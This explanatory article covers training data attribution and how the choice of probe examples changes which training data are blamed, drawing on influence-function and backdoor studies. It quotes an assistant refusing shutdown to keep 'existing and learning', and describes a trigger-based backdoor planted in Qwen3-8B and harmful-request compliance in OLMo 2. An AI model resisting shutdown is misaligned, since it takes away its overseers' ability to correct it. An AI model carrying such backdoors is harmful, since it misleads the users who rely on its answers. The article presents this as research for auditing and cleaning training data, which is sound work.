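# How the choice of probe examples determines what a behaviour attribution traces

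## What are probe examples, and what does tracing a behaviour to training data involve?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a machine learning model does. It is called behaviour attribution when it traces a general tendency, such as toxicity or deception. The awkward first step is to turn that tendency into something a computer can calculate.

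Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot has started insulting people. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that predicts text, which the company trained further on 100,000 recorded conversations. An investigator wants to know which of those conversations made it insulting. Most attribution methods cannot take the word "insulting" as input, so she picks examples of the behaviour. In one, a customer asks why a spreadsheet formula fails and the reply calls him an idiot. In another, a customer asks for a refund and gets a sneering reply. Each prompt with its reply is a probe example, and together they form the probe set. Papers more often use the terms "query" or "test example", and *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses "reference set".

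A well-known probe example from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) is a short dialogue in which a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". The researchers searched part of the training data for the passages that, by their estimate, did most to make that refusal probable. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the top passage was science fiction in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages included one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, which had little in common with the dialogue beyond the word "existing".

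### Remove a document, retrain, compare

Every such list is an attempt to answer a counterfactual question: how would the model behave if this document had been missing from its training? *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the aim as apportioning credit and blame among the training examples. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The investigator deletes one document, retrains the model from the same starting point, and measures how its behaviour on the probe examples has changed. She then puts the document back and repeats the process with the next one.

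With 100,000 conversations, she would need to retrain the model 100,000 times. Retraining takes a lot of compute even when studies use it only to spot-check their attributions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for that check. Jiao and colleagues note that retraining on sampled subsets of the data, an approximation that takes less compute, still needs hundreds of training runs.

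Leave-one-out has weaknesses besides the amount of computation it requires. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result of deleting a single example is highly sensitive to this randomness. Leave-one-out can also miss the combined effect of related documents. If a thousand conversations in the company's data contain insults, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, although deleting all thousand could stop the chatbot's insults. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite work in which a group's total effect was much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects.

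### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into deep learning. Instead of deleting a document, they imagine giving it a little extra weight in training, and they use calculus to work out how the finished model would shift. Training normally looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all documents as small as possible, where the loss on a text is low if the model finds the text probable. Add a small multiple ε of the loss on one document z, and the best parameters move slightly. Their rate of movement at ε = 0 is −H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying by the sensitivity of the behaviour to the parameters gives the influence function:

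I(z,q) = −∇B(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The symbols mean the following.

- z is a training document, and q is a probe example.
- B(q) is the readout, a number that software computes from the model on the probe example. Most often it is the loss on the reply.
- L(z) is the loss on the training document.
- ∇ marks a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the quantity rises as that parameter increases. The raised T lays the first list on its side, so that the whole product comes out as a single number.
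- H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished model. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as measuring the other training examples' resistance to a change in the parameters. If changing a parameter would worsen the model's fit to much of the data, the curvature is high and one document can shift that parameter only a little. The same document can shift a parameter further if the rest of the data barely constrain it.

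If the readout is the loss on an insulting reply, a negative I(z,q) means that extra weight on z lowers that loss and makes the insult more probable. The investigator is therefore looking for conversations with negative scores. Deleting z from a set of n documents corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the readout is −I(z,q)/n. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the minus sign because they define influence through reduced weight, so a high score in one paper can mean what a low score means in another.

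The probe example appears only in the factor ∇B(q). The Hessian and the gradients of the training documents are the same whether the investigator is tracing insults or flattery. Grosse and colleagues therefore save work by multiplying ∇B(q)ᵀ by the inverse Hessian first, then combining the result with each document's gradient. A set of probes also enters only through ∇B(q). In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) write the usual readout for a set as the sum of the losses on its members. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so fifty insults end up as one list of numbers. Anything the insults share, such as contempt for the customer or the subject of spreadsheets, accumulates in that list, and the formula doesn't separate one shared feature from another.

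### Gradient similarity

For a large language model, the Hessian is too big to compute and invert exactly, since it has a row and a column for every parameter. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which breaks the matrix into manageable blocks. A simpler but cruder approximation is to replace H with the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. The score then measures gradient similarity, so a document scores highly if a training step on it would push the parameters in the same direction as a step on the probe example. Implementations often divide each gradient by its length so that documents with unusually large gradients do not dominate.

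An invented model with two parameters shows the effect of the Hessian, H. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) for the readout, (2, 0) for document a and (0, 1) for document b. H has curvature 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, with no interaction between them. The influence of a is −(1 × ¼ × 2) = −0.5 and that of b is −(1 × 1 × 1) = −1, so b ranks above a. Replacing H with the identity changes the scores to −2 and −1, which puts a above b.

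*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient similarity estimates the effect of one extra training step on z, whereas the influence function estimates the effect of slightly changing z's weight and letting training converge again. Leave-one-out measures the effect of a complete retraining without z. These are different counterfactuals, and they can rank the same documents differently even when computed exactly.

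How far influence estimates can be trusted depends on the model. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that predicted changes closely matched the changes after retraining. The mathematics assumes a model at a true minimum of its loss, but developers rarely train large language models that far. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match full retraining poorly in neural networks, and reinterpret the scores as describing a more local change that keeps the model close to its present state. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of filtering or reweighting the data. Li and colleagues distinguish these errors from a mismatch in the question itself, since even a perfect calculation would trace only the readout that someone specified.

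### Disposition, probe set and readout

The investigator cares about the chatbot's tendency to insult people, which extends to customers who have not used it yet and subjects nobody has raised. This tendency is the target disposition. Her fifty examples are a sample of it, perhaps a lopsided one if she took them all from complaints about spreadsheets. The readout is one step further from the disposition, because it reduces the model's handling of those examples to a number.

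That number can't be the share of replies that a human reader would find insulting, even if she would like it to be. A model produces text by picking discrete words, and a reader's verdict is not a smooth function of the parameters, so there is no gradient to take. Li and colleagues call the usable substitute a surrogate. They observe that the loss on the query remains the common default, although researchers often don't examine whether it captures the behaviour.

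The loss on a probe reply can fail to isolate the behaviour being traced. Suppose the reply is "Your formula is missing a closing bracket, you idiot". Its loss adds up contributions from every word, and most of the words concern the bracket. A training document that teaches the model about brackets will lower the loss, and so will one that teaches it to call people idiots. A document can also make the written insult more probable while the chatbot still answers politely every time. Comparing the insulting reply with a polite reply to the same prompt removes part of the problem, since both mention the bracket. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses such pairs because the gradient from a single prompt and reply reflects the wording and content of that text as well as the concept.

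### Three ways to specify the behaviour

Besides differentiating a readout on probe examples, researchers can tell a method what to look for by using contrasting examples to find an activation direction. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers average the activations on texts that show a trait, then subtract the average on texts that lack it. The difference is a direction in which activations tend to move when the trait is present. The method then scores each document by how well it lines up with that direction.

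The method in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) would suit the insulting chatbot, since "acerbic" is among its 240 traits. For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The researchers generated 2,400 replies under each kind of instruction, had a judge score how strongly each reply showed the trait, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. Kowal and colleagues combine the two approaches by using the strength of activation along such a direction as the readout in the influence function.

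The third way is to use a written rubric. The investigator describes the behaviour, and a language model scores every training document against the description. This doesn't require gradients or any other access to the internals of the model being investigated.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, applied all three methods to the same behaviours, and their materials show how a person's choices affect each method. One behaviour was the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. The rubric awards +5 to a reply that says so prominently and +3 to one that validates feelings without the word "valid", a difference that someone had to choose. One language model used the rubric to score the documents. Another used it to write the contrasting replies for the activation direction, aiming for scores of +5 and −5. The third method, EK-FAC, used a set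 of target queries. Agreement between the rubric scores and the activation direction would be weak evidence that either had captured the habit, since both depend on the same wording.

People still shape the probe examples when a model writes them. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, traced why the language model OLMo 2 began to comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Another model wrote 8,000 candidate requests, but it followed a plan with 20 categories of harm, and the formatting instructions came from a pool of 12 that the researchers wrote by hand. After filtering, 150 prompts defined the direction.

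Goodfire's title also shows that "probe" is used in two senses. In research on the internals of models, a "probe" is usually a simple classifier that detects a trait from a model's activations, or the direction that such a classifier finds. Rosser and Lee also use the word this way. A probe example, by contrast, is a piece of text. The two are connected because finding a direction requires example texts, but a method that a paper's title calls "probe-based" normally uses an activation direction.

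### What people do with the results

The most common use of tracing is to find the documents behind a behaviour, delete them and retrain the model. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025) does this for gender bias and for data that makes models easier to talk into unsafe answers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses tracing to diagnose harmful content and factual errors. Auditors can also use it to judge whole sources of data. Goodfire examined about 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies generated by 20 language models. Removing the 30,000 pairs that best matched the direction cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, and removing everything from the four worst models cut it by 84%.

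Because these decisions are so large, a badly chosen probe set can do serious harm. If the spreadsheet examples lead the investigator to blunt but harmless conversations about formulas, the company deletes useful data, pays for a retraining and may blame whoever supplied the conversations, and the chatbot still insults customers who ask for refunds.

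## How do the probe examples change which training data are blamed?

The investigator of the insulting chatbot must choose which insults to trace, and her choice can change which training conversations she blames. Suppose she is comparing two conversations. In document A, a support agent treats a customer with cold contempt but never swears. In document B, an agent and a customer swear cheerfully about a broken printer and part on good terms. She wants to find the source of the chatbot's contempt, so she is looking for document A.

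Suppose two numbers summarize the gradient of each text, the first for contempt and the second for profanity. Document A has (1.0, 0.1) and document B has (0.3, 1.2). A document's score is a simple gradient similarity, calculated by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers for the probe replies and adding the results. A higher score means the document does more to promote the probe replies.

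If her probe examples are insults that contain swear words, their gradients might average (0.6, 0.8). A then scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.68 and B scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.14, so the friendly swearing in B gets the blame. If she picks examples of polite contempt instead, the average might be (1.0, 0.1), and A scores 1.01 while B scores 0.42. The ranking flips even though the model, documents and formula are the same and both calculations are exact.

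She could also mix the two kinds of insult. With these numbers, B overtakes A once sworn insults make up more than about 56% of the set, and the share in her set may depend only on which complaints she received. Collecting more sworn insults would not help, since their average would stay near (0.6, 0.8).

### Influence is relative to a question

Li and colleagues turn this point into a general definition. A document has an influence only relative to a behaviour measure, an intervention and a counterfactual training process. The behaviour measure, B, is the readout on a probe example. The intervention is what happens to the document, such as deletion or extra weight. The training process is what the model does next, which could be a single training step or a complete retraining. The influence of document z on probe q is then

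I(z,q) = E[B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ)]

Here θ are the parameters of the actual model, and θ′ are the parameters after the intervention and further training. E is the average over the randomness in training.

A disagreement between two methods can therefore be a specification mismatch, where they estimate different quantities and both may be right, or an approximation error, where they estimate the same quantity and at least one is wrong. More computation reduces only approximation error. If an investigator with unlimited computing power used leave-one-out retraining to trace the insults that contain swearing and then the polite ones, any difference between the two lists of training data would be a specification mismatch.

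Li and colleagues also split the usual gradient-based score into factors:

score = −s_B(q)ᵀ K(q,z) s_ℓ(z)

- s_B(q) is the behaviour signal. It describes how the readout responds when the model's outputs on the probe example change.
- K(q,z) is the interaction. It describes how far a change in the model's outputs on the document carries over to its outputs on the probe example, given the training process.
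- s_ℓ(z) is the training signal. It describes how the loss on the document responds to the model's outputs there. If the model already predicts a document almost perfectly, this signal is close to zero and the document gets a score near zero.

For the insulting reply about the missing bracket, using the loss as the readout gives the behaviour signal an entry for every word, while using the probability of "idiot" gives it entries only for that word. Changing the readout alters only the behaviour signal, but replacing the spreadsheet complaint with a refund complaint also alters the interaction, because K depends on the probe's text. Changing the probe texts can therefore affect a ranking in more ways than changing the readout, although researchers have experimented much more with the readout.

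Li and colleagues prove that two readouts give the same exact ranking if one always rises when the other does, as a reply's probability and its negative loss do. The proof covers only one probe example at a time. Over a set of examples, adding up losses and averaging probabilities can produce different rankings, because the average gives more weight to replies that the model already finds likely.

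### Exact rankings that disagree

To separate mismatch from approximation error, Li and colleagues needed a model for which they could calculate influence almost exactly. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose training loss has a single lowest point, on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. Each run had 20,000 training images, 1,000 probe images and 1,000 candidate training images to rank. They trained the model for one step on a candidate and recorded the exact change in four readouts on each probe.

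They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The loss and the "soft margin", which rises whenever the loss falls, gave identical rankings, as the proof implies. Between the loss and the "hard margin", which is the correct class's raw score minus that of its strongest rival, τ was 0.747. Between the loss and the logit, which is the correct class's raw score alone, τ was only 0.408, meaning that they put about 70% of pairs of training images in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

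Changes to the other parts of the question also mattered. Agreement between deleting an image and giving it extra weight fell from 0.980 for a tiny weight to 0.771 for a large one. Rankings from taking one training step were almost unrelated to those from letting the model settle into a new optimum (τ = 0.043). In this test, the training process made a bigger difference than the readout. The readout's effect also depended on the model. A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, showed the same pattern for the logit (0.501), but the loss and the hard margin nearly agreed (0.944).

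### Changing the readout in practical tasks

Researchers cannot calculate exact influence in larger models, so Li and colleagues planted training examples known to cause the behaviour and checked how well each method found them. They report the result as AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. It equals 1 if the method ranks all the planted examples first, and roughly their share of the data if the ranking is random.

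In one experiment, the training data at fault were mislabelled photographs. The researchers relabelled 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs at random, trained a network, and used 5,000 correctly labelled photographs as probes. They tried several estimators, including TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over copies of the model saved during training, and LiSSA, which iteratively approximates the inverse Hessian in the influence function.

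Switching the readout from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602. The same switch lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421, and LiSSA did best with the hard margin, at 0.587. Deleting the top 10% of TracIn's list and retraining raised the network's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the logit and 1.1 points with the loss, while deleting photographs at random lowered it by 1.7 points. Because a readout can be good for one estimator and bad for another, it is hard to read these results as a test of the readout alone.

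A second experiment gives clearer evidence because the best readout depended on what the researchers wanted to find. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from the ScienceQA dataset, each with a written explanation and an answer. In 500 examples, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. For instance, one explanation says that 2 inches is the better estimate for the length of a car key, but the answer given is 2 feet. In another 500, they kept the correct answer but replaced the explanation with an irrelevant one, such as one about water being wet.

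Readouts based only on the answer identified the corrupted answers well, with AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94 depending on the estimator. The loss on the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13, little better than chance. The explanation loss was better at identifying the corrupted explanations. With gradient similarity, it scored 0.596, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin. The same reversal occurred in two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. An investigator who wants to know what made a model's replies "wrong" would therefore get different documents depending on whether she measured the answer or the explanation.

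The third experiment used a conditional backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only in certain circumstances. In 500 poisoned examples, the question carried the label "Review Set" and a note about a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 examples had the same kind of note under the label "Practice Set", with the correct answer. A method that looked only for the note would therefore pick out harmless examples too. After training, Qwen3-8B gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of questions that had both the "Review Set" label and the note.

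TracIn found the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.872 when the readout was the logit of the wrong answer, and 0.481 when it was the loss on the full reply. With the loss on the explanation, the AUPRC was 0.104, the same as chance. Li and colleagues then deleted the top 500 examples on the list from the wrong-answer logit and retrained. The backdoor worked on about 5% of questions, as it did when they deleted all the poisoned examples. When they used the full-reply list instead, it worked on 56% on average, with large differences between runs.

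### Changing the probe inputs

These comparisons keep the probe example fixed and change what the software measures on it. In one further test of the backdoor, Li and colleagues changed the examples too, asking the probe questions with and without the trigger. They measured the logit of either the planted wrong answer or the correct one. TracIn's AUPRC for finding the poisoned training data was as follows.

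| Probe question | Planted wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 0.872 | 0.061 |
| Without the trigger | 0.308 | 0.165 |

Leaving out the trigger cut the score by more than half. Using the trigger with the correct answer gave an AUPRC well below the 0.105 that random order achieves. When a tenth of the examples are poisoned, the lowest possible AUPRC is about 0.05, so the poisoned examples must have been almost entirely at the bottom of this list. That makes sense, because the list now ranks examples by how much they support the correct answer, and the poisoned ones work against it. Someone who read only the top of the list would wrongly rule out the examples responsible for the behaviour.

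A smaller change is to add a contrast to an existing probe. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with a particular grammatical pattern from a training corpus, retrained small language models to confirm that the removal mattered, and tested whether they could find those sentences using influence scores. They ranked the training data once by its influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and once by the difference between that influence and its influence on an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself".

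The two rankings were fairly similar for sentences with "there are", word order in questions and facts about the world. For reflexives like "himself", and for words like "anymore" that normally need a negation, the correct sentence was not enough without the contrast with its incorrect twin. A plausible reason is that the twin cancels out the words the two sentences share, much as a polite reply to the same prompt does for the missing bracket.

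Other studies found that changing the probes made little difference. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) traced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad material starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The bad material in this study was wrong advice about careers, cars or education. The probes were replies to 44 questions, which ranged from what the model would do as ruler of the world to how to put out burning oil. They calculated influence with 22, 36 or all 44 of the questions, sorted the training examples into ten groups by score, and trained a separate model on each group. The relation between a group's score and the resulting misalignment was very similar however many questions they used.

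They also divided the questions by subject, into worldview, everyday advice and safety. Scores from one subject still predicted misalignment on the others, and matching the subject gave only a small advantage. This is the closest test yet of the investigator's choice between insults about spreadsheets and insults about refunds, and it suggests that the choice matters little.

This result may not generalise. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten replies to each question, had another model judge how harmful they were, and weighted each reply by how far its judgement lay from that question's average. Harmful and harmless replies therefore counted in opposite directions. A probe set of fifty insults with no polite counterparts would lack that protection. All the training examples were also bad advice of one kind, so they included no equivalent of the friendly swearing that a poor probe set might pick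 out. Finally, retraining could give similar results even if the lists of blamed examples differed, since different examples can have similar effects.

Rankings seem to change more when the new probes differ more from the old ones. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared rankings of 200 training examples behind a model's refusals. Between two sets of harmful requests with different proportions of each class, the rank correlation was 0.862, and the two top-50 lists shared 40 examples. When one set also contained harmless requests, the correlation fell to between 0.627 and 0.721. For comparison, Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from the same model trained with different random seeds.

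Fresh examples from a single source change even less. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a gradient-free method that selects training data based on which neurons the target examples activate. With 200 examples from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the method selected 94% of the same data as with 10,000.

A stable ranking may also mean that the method barely responds to the probes. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, found this problem when they used gradients to choose long worked solutions for training a model in mathematics, science or programming. They gave the method a small set of example problems for each target skill, but the rankings for different skills were highly similar. Just 50 shared directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation in the candidate solutions' gradients.

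In the two-number example, suppose profanity in the company's documents ranged from 0 to 100 and contempt only from 0 to 1. Even the polite probes, at (1.0, 0.1), would rank documents mainly by profanity, because 0.1 × 100 is larger than 1.0 × 1. To correct for this kind of imbalance, Lee and colleagues subtract the average gradient and remove the dominant directions before making any comparisons. Using only the 50 dominant directions, they could correctly identify which of five mathematical targets a ranking came from 56% of the time. With those directions removed, they could do so 71% of the time. Models trained on data selected with the correction averaged 60.7 on eight mathematics tests, compared with 57.0 and 58.0 for two earlier gradient methods.

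### A graded test with tables

The studies so far swap one set of probes for another. A more demanding test is to change the behaviour gradually and see whether the attribution changes with it. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a tabular foundation model, which learns from thousands of artificial tables how to make predictions from new ones. They generated 5,000 artificial tasks and recorded how they made each one, including whether the table had missing values, whether its data shifted between the worked examples and the questions, and whether it contained a shortcut, meaning a column that predicts the answer only through a spurious correlation.

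The researchers kept the model and the training tasks fixed, introduced the same defects into the evaluation data at increasing severity, and recalculated the attribution each time. As a defect grew worse, the scores of training tasks with the matching defect tended to rise, with rank correlations of at least 0.63. Because only the evaluation data changed, this is direct evidence that attribution responds to it.

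The evidence is weaker than the correlation makes it look. Some tests had only four levels of severity, and four points can easily line up by chance. For some defects, the researchers also could not distinguish the response from the controls. Across the full ranking, scores separated matching from non-matching tasks only modestly, at 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

Bouadi and colleagues also checked their attributions by deleting tasks and retraining. Removing the top-scoring 5% of tasks lowered the model's average ROC-AUC, an accuracy score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, by 0.013, while removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002. Among tasks with shortcuts, removing the highest-scoring ones reduced performance on the shortcut test by 0.043, and removing random ones reduced it by 0.016. The two checks did not always favour the same method. The top of TracIn's list contained 1.81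 times the usual share of shortcut tasks, compared with 1.60 for the influence function, but deleting the influence function's choices had the larger effect.

Few experiments have changed only the probe inputs while holding the model and its training data fixed, and most of them date from 2026. For language models, the backdoor test shows that a badly matched probe can reverse a ranking, while the work on emergent misalignment shows that changing the questions can leave the practical result almost unchanged. A probe either met the backdoor's condition or did not, but broad tendencies such as contempt have no such sharp boundary, and nobody has yet measured how often their rankings reverse.

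### Could poor approximation explain the disagreement?

An older explanation for conflicting attributions is that the methods are inaccurate. Influence functions had a reputation for being "fragile" in neural networks because their predictions often failed to match the results of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* by splitting the gap between prediction and retraining into five parts.

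Influence functions and leave-one-out retraining give different results for five reasons. Three are differences in what the two methods measure. Retraining starts from scratch, whereas influence functions describe changes near the finished model. Practical influence functions also include a damping term that keeps the parameters close to their current values. Developers usually stop training early, so retraining also captures the effect of training for longer. The other two reasons are errors in the influence estimate. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line, and the software solves the equations only approximately.

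Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, from the training data of a range of models and measured each part of the gap. The three differences in the question were the largest parts, and for most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller. They then defined the question that influence functions do answer, which is how the model would change if it had to adjust to losing one example while keeping its other predictions close to what they are now. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, influence estimates correlated at −0.55 with retraining from scratch and at 0.98 with the answer to this question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses the same interpretation in its study of grammar, treating influence as a response to extra weight on a sentence instead of a forecast of retraining.

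That result weakened the case against influence functions but did not settle the question. The language models that Bae and colleagues tested had only two layers, and large models need much cruder approximations. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly across several tasks and suggests that earlier successes came more from the choice of case studies than from accurate computation. Three of the people who wrote it, including Li, now attribute much of the disagreement to mismatched questions.

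Approximation still affects attributions in recent experiments. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of applying almost the same Hessian approximation to the same probes. One method, which handles probes in batches, correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75. But the test used just 16 pairs of probe sentences for each grammatical pattern, and the top ten results were nearly as relevant, with at most six percentage points fewer hits. Li and colleagues found that approximate rankings drifted further from exact ones as the change to the model grew, even when the question stayed the same.

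The backdoor experiment is harder to classify. With the same probes and the same logit readout, TracIn scored 0.872 and plain gradient similarity scored 0.221. One could call this gap approximation error, since gradient similarity uses only the finished model, or a mismatch, since TracIn follows the model through training and so describes a different process. The framework allows either description. Li and colleagues even show that comparing a model's internal features, with no reference to training, exactly answers a suitably constructed question. If every method is exact for some question, the distinction between error and mismatch is useful only to someone who has already chosen a question.

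The FashionMNIST results rule out inaccuracy as the whole explanation, because the rankings disagreed even though the readout comparison used no approximation. They cannot show how large the same effect is in a language model, where calculating exact influence still takes too much computation. In any case, inaccuracy and the choice of probe examples need different remedies. A better approximation would give the investigator a more accurate list of the conversations behind her insults containing swear words, but the friendly swearing about the printer could still be at the top of it.

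## What would make a probe set a valid measure of a behaviour?

The investigator wants to find the source of her chatbot's contempt, but she can observe only how the model handles particular examples. Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, which they cannot observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out what would justify treating a test score as a measure of such an attribute, which they called a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports treating the score as a measure of the construct. In the investigator's case, the construct is the target disposition, the probe examples are the test items and the readout is the score.

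### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to observable behaviour and to other constructs. If the chatbot is contemptuous, it should sneer at beginners, mock spelling mistakes and speak badly of customers when it writes notes to staff. The investigator can check each of these predictions. If her readout improves but the chatbot still mocks spelling mistakes, either the probe set is poor or it is wrong to treat contempt as a single trait. Researchers keep a construct as long as its predictions hold, but they never prove it correct.

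In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which restates a theory he published in 1989, Messick argues that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, rather than to the test itself. For example, a probe set of fifty insults full of swear words might support the conclusion that certain conversations taught a model to swear at customers, but not that they made it contemptuous.

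Kane turned this into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester writes out every inference and assumption between the responses and the final conclusion, then checks whether the chain is complete and each step is plausible. The investigator's chain might run as follows.

1. The fifty replies are contemptuous.
2. They are a fair sample of the contemptuous replies the chatbot could give.
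3. The loss on them tracks how readily the chatbot gives such replies.
4. A conversation that changes this loss therefore changes the chatbot's contempt.
5. Deleting the conversations with the largest effect will make the chatbot more polite.

Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. The American professional standards for testing, quoted in Shepard (2016), *Evaluating test validity*, similarly define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use.

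Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this. They argue that a test is valid if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. This makes validity a property of the test, and researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores instead of collecting correlations with other attributes. *Whose consensus is it anyway?*, a comment on the dispute, notes that many psychometricians still assume "validity" means whether a test measures what it is supposed to, although the consensus definition concerns whether an interpretation is justified.

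The disagreement matters in practice if the chatbot has no general contempt. Suppose it learned to sneer at spreadsheet questions from one batch of conversations and at refund requests from another, and nothing connects the two habits. Under Messick's and Kane's accounts, the investigator could use "contempt" as a label for both, provided she claims no more than that. Under the causal account, no probe set could be a valid measure of the chatbot's contempt, because there is no general contempt to cause the readout. The causal account seems the better guide here, since attribution is a search for causes. The two habits have separate causes, and a single ranked list would mix them together.

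### Too narrow and too broad

Messick names two main threats to validity and holds that every assessment suffers from both to some degree. The first, construct under-representation, occurs when a test misses important parts of the construct. A toxicity probe set has this fault if all its replies contain slurs or swear words. Such a set omits threats in clean language, polite contempt and insinuations about a customer's nationality, so documents that teach those forms of toxicity may get low scores.

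Construct-irrelevant variance means that the scores also vary systematically with something outside the construct. If the toxic replies all come from arguments about football, the readout will also respond to documents about football, including friendly ones. As with the sworn insults, collecting more replies from the same source would not help. One probe set can easily have both faults. The football replies, for example, probably also contain little polite contempt.

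Messick also separates irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. A history exam written in needlessly hard prose is irrelevantly difficult for weak readers, so their marks come out too low. Similarly, a probe that uses a toxic reply in an obscure dialect could understate a model's toxicity, because the model would assign the words a low probability however toxic it was. Irrelevant easiness comes from extraneous clues that let people answer correctly without the ability being tested. A prompt such as "Write the rudest reply you can" contains such a clue, since a model that merely follows instructions will produce an insult.

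Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Swearing is irrelevant if toxicity means contempt for the customer, but relevant if toxicity means anything a customer would complain about. Cronbach and Meehl describe two people who use "aggressiveness" differently. One applies it only to open assault, and the other also applies it to repressed hostility, so the same evidence convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. If an investigator never defines "toxic", her readers may likewise disagree about whether her probe set measures toxicity.

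### When the readout changes and the disposition does not

For an attribution to trace a disposition, the probe examples must express the disposition, and any change in the readout on those examples must reflect a change in it. The second condition can fail even when the examples are good.

Suppose the fifty probe replies are all unmistakably contemptuous, and most of them open with a sarcastic "Oh, wonderful". The training data include 400 conversations in which cheerful agents say "Oh, wonderful" and mean it. If the company deletes those conversations and retrains the model, the phrase becomes rarer and the loss on the probe replies rises sharply, but the chatbot still insults 8 customers in every 100, now opening with "Oh, brilliant". Deleting 100 conversations in which agents really do sneer would have cut that rate to 2 in 100, but the loss on the probe replies would have risen less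 because those agents use other words. An exact calculation of each group's effect on that loss would therefore rank the cheerful conversations above the sneering ones.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem in schools. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores on an intelligence test, the rise in scores supports the test's validity. If it improves only their scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning, even if its questions look sensible.

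The example also shows that Borsboom and colleagues' causal condition is not sufficient for attribution, though it is necessary on their account. A more contemptuous model would give the fifty replies a higher probability, so the disposition does affect the readout. But attribution requires inferring a change in the disposition from a change in the readout, which works only if other causes have little effect on the readout.

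Tests for people mostly compare one person with another, whereas attribution compares versions of one model trained on slightly different data. A probe set could correctly rank twenty chatbots from politest to rudest and still be poor at measuring how removing a particular document from the training data changes one model's politeness.

### Evidence that a probe set is valid

Content evidence shows that the items are a good sample of the behaviour. In Cronbach and Meehl's method, the investigator defines a universe of possible items and samples from it systematically. For toxicity, the investigator would list its forms, such as threats, slurs and sneers, and the situations in which customers meet them, then draw examples from each combination of form and situation. This helps show that the examples express the disposition, but it cannot show that the readout tracks it.

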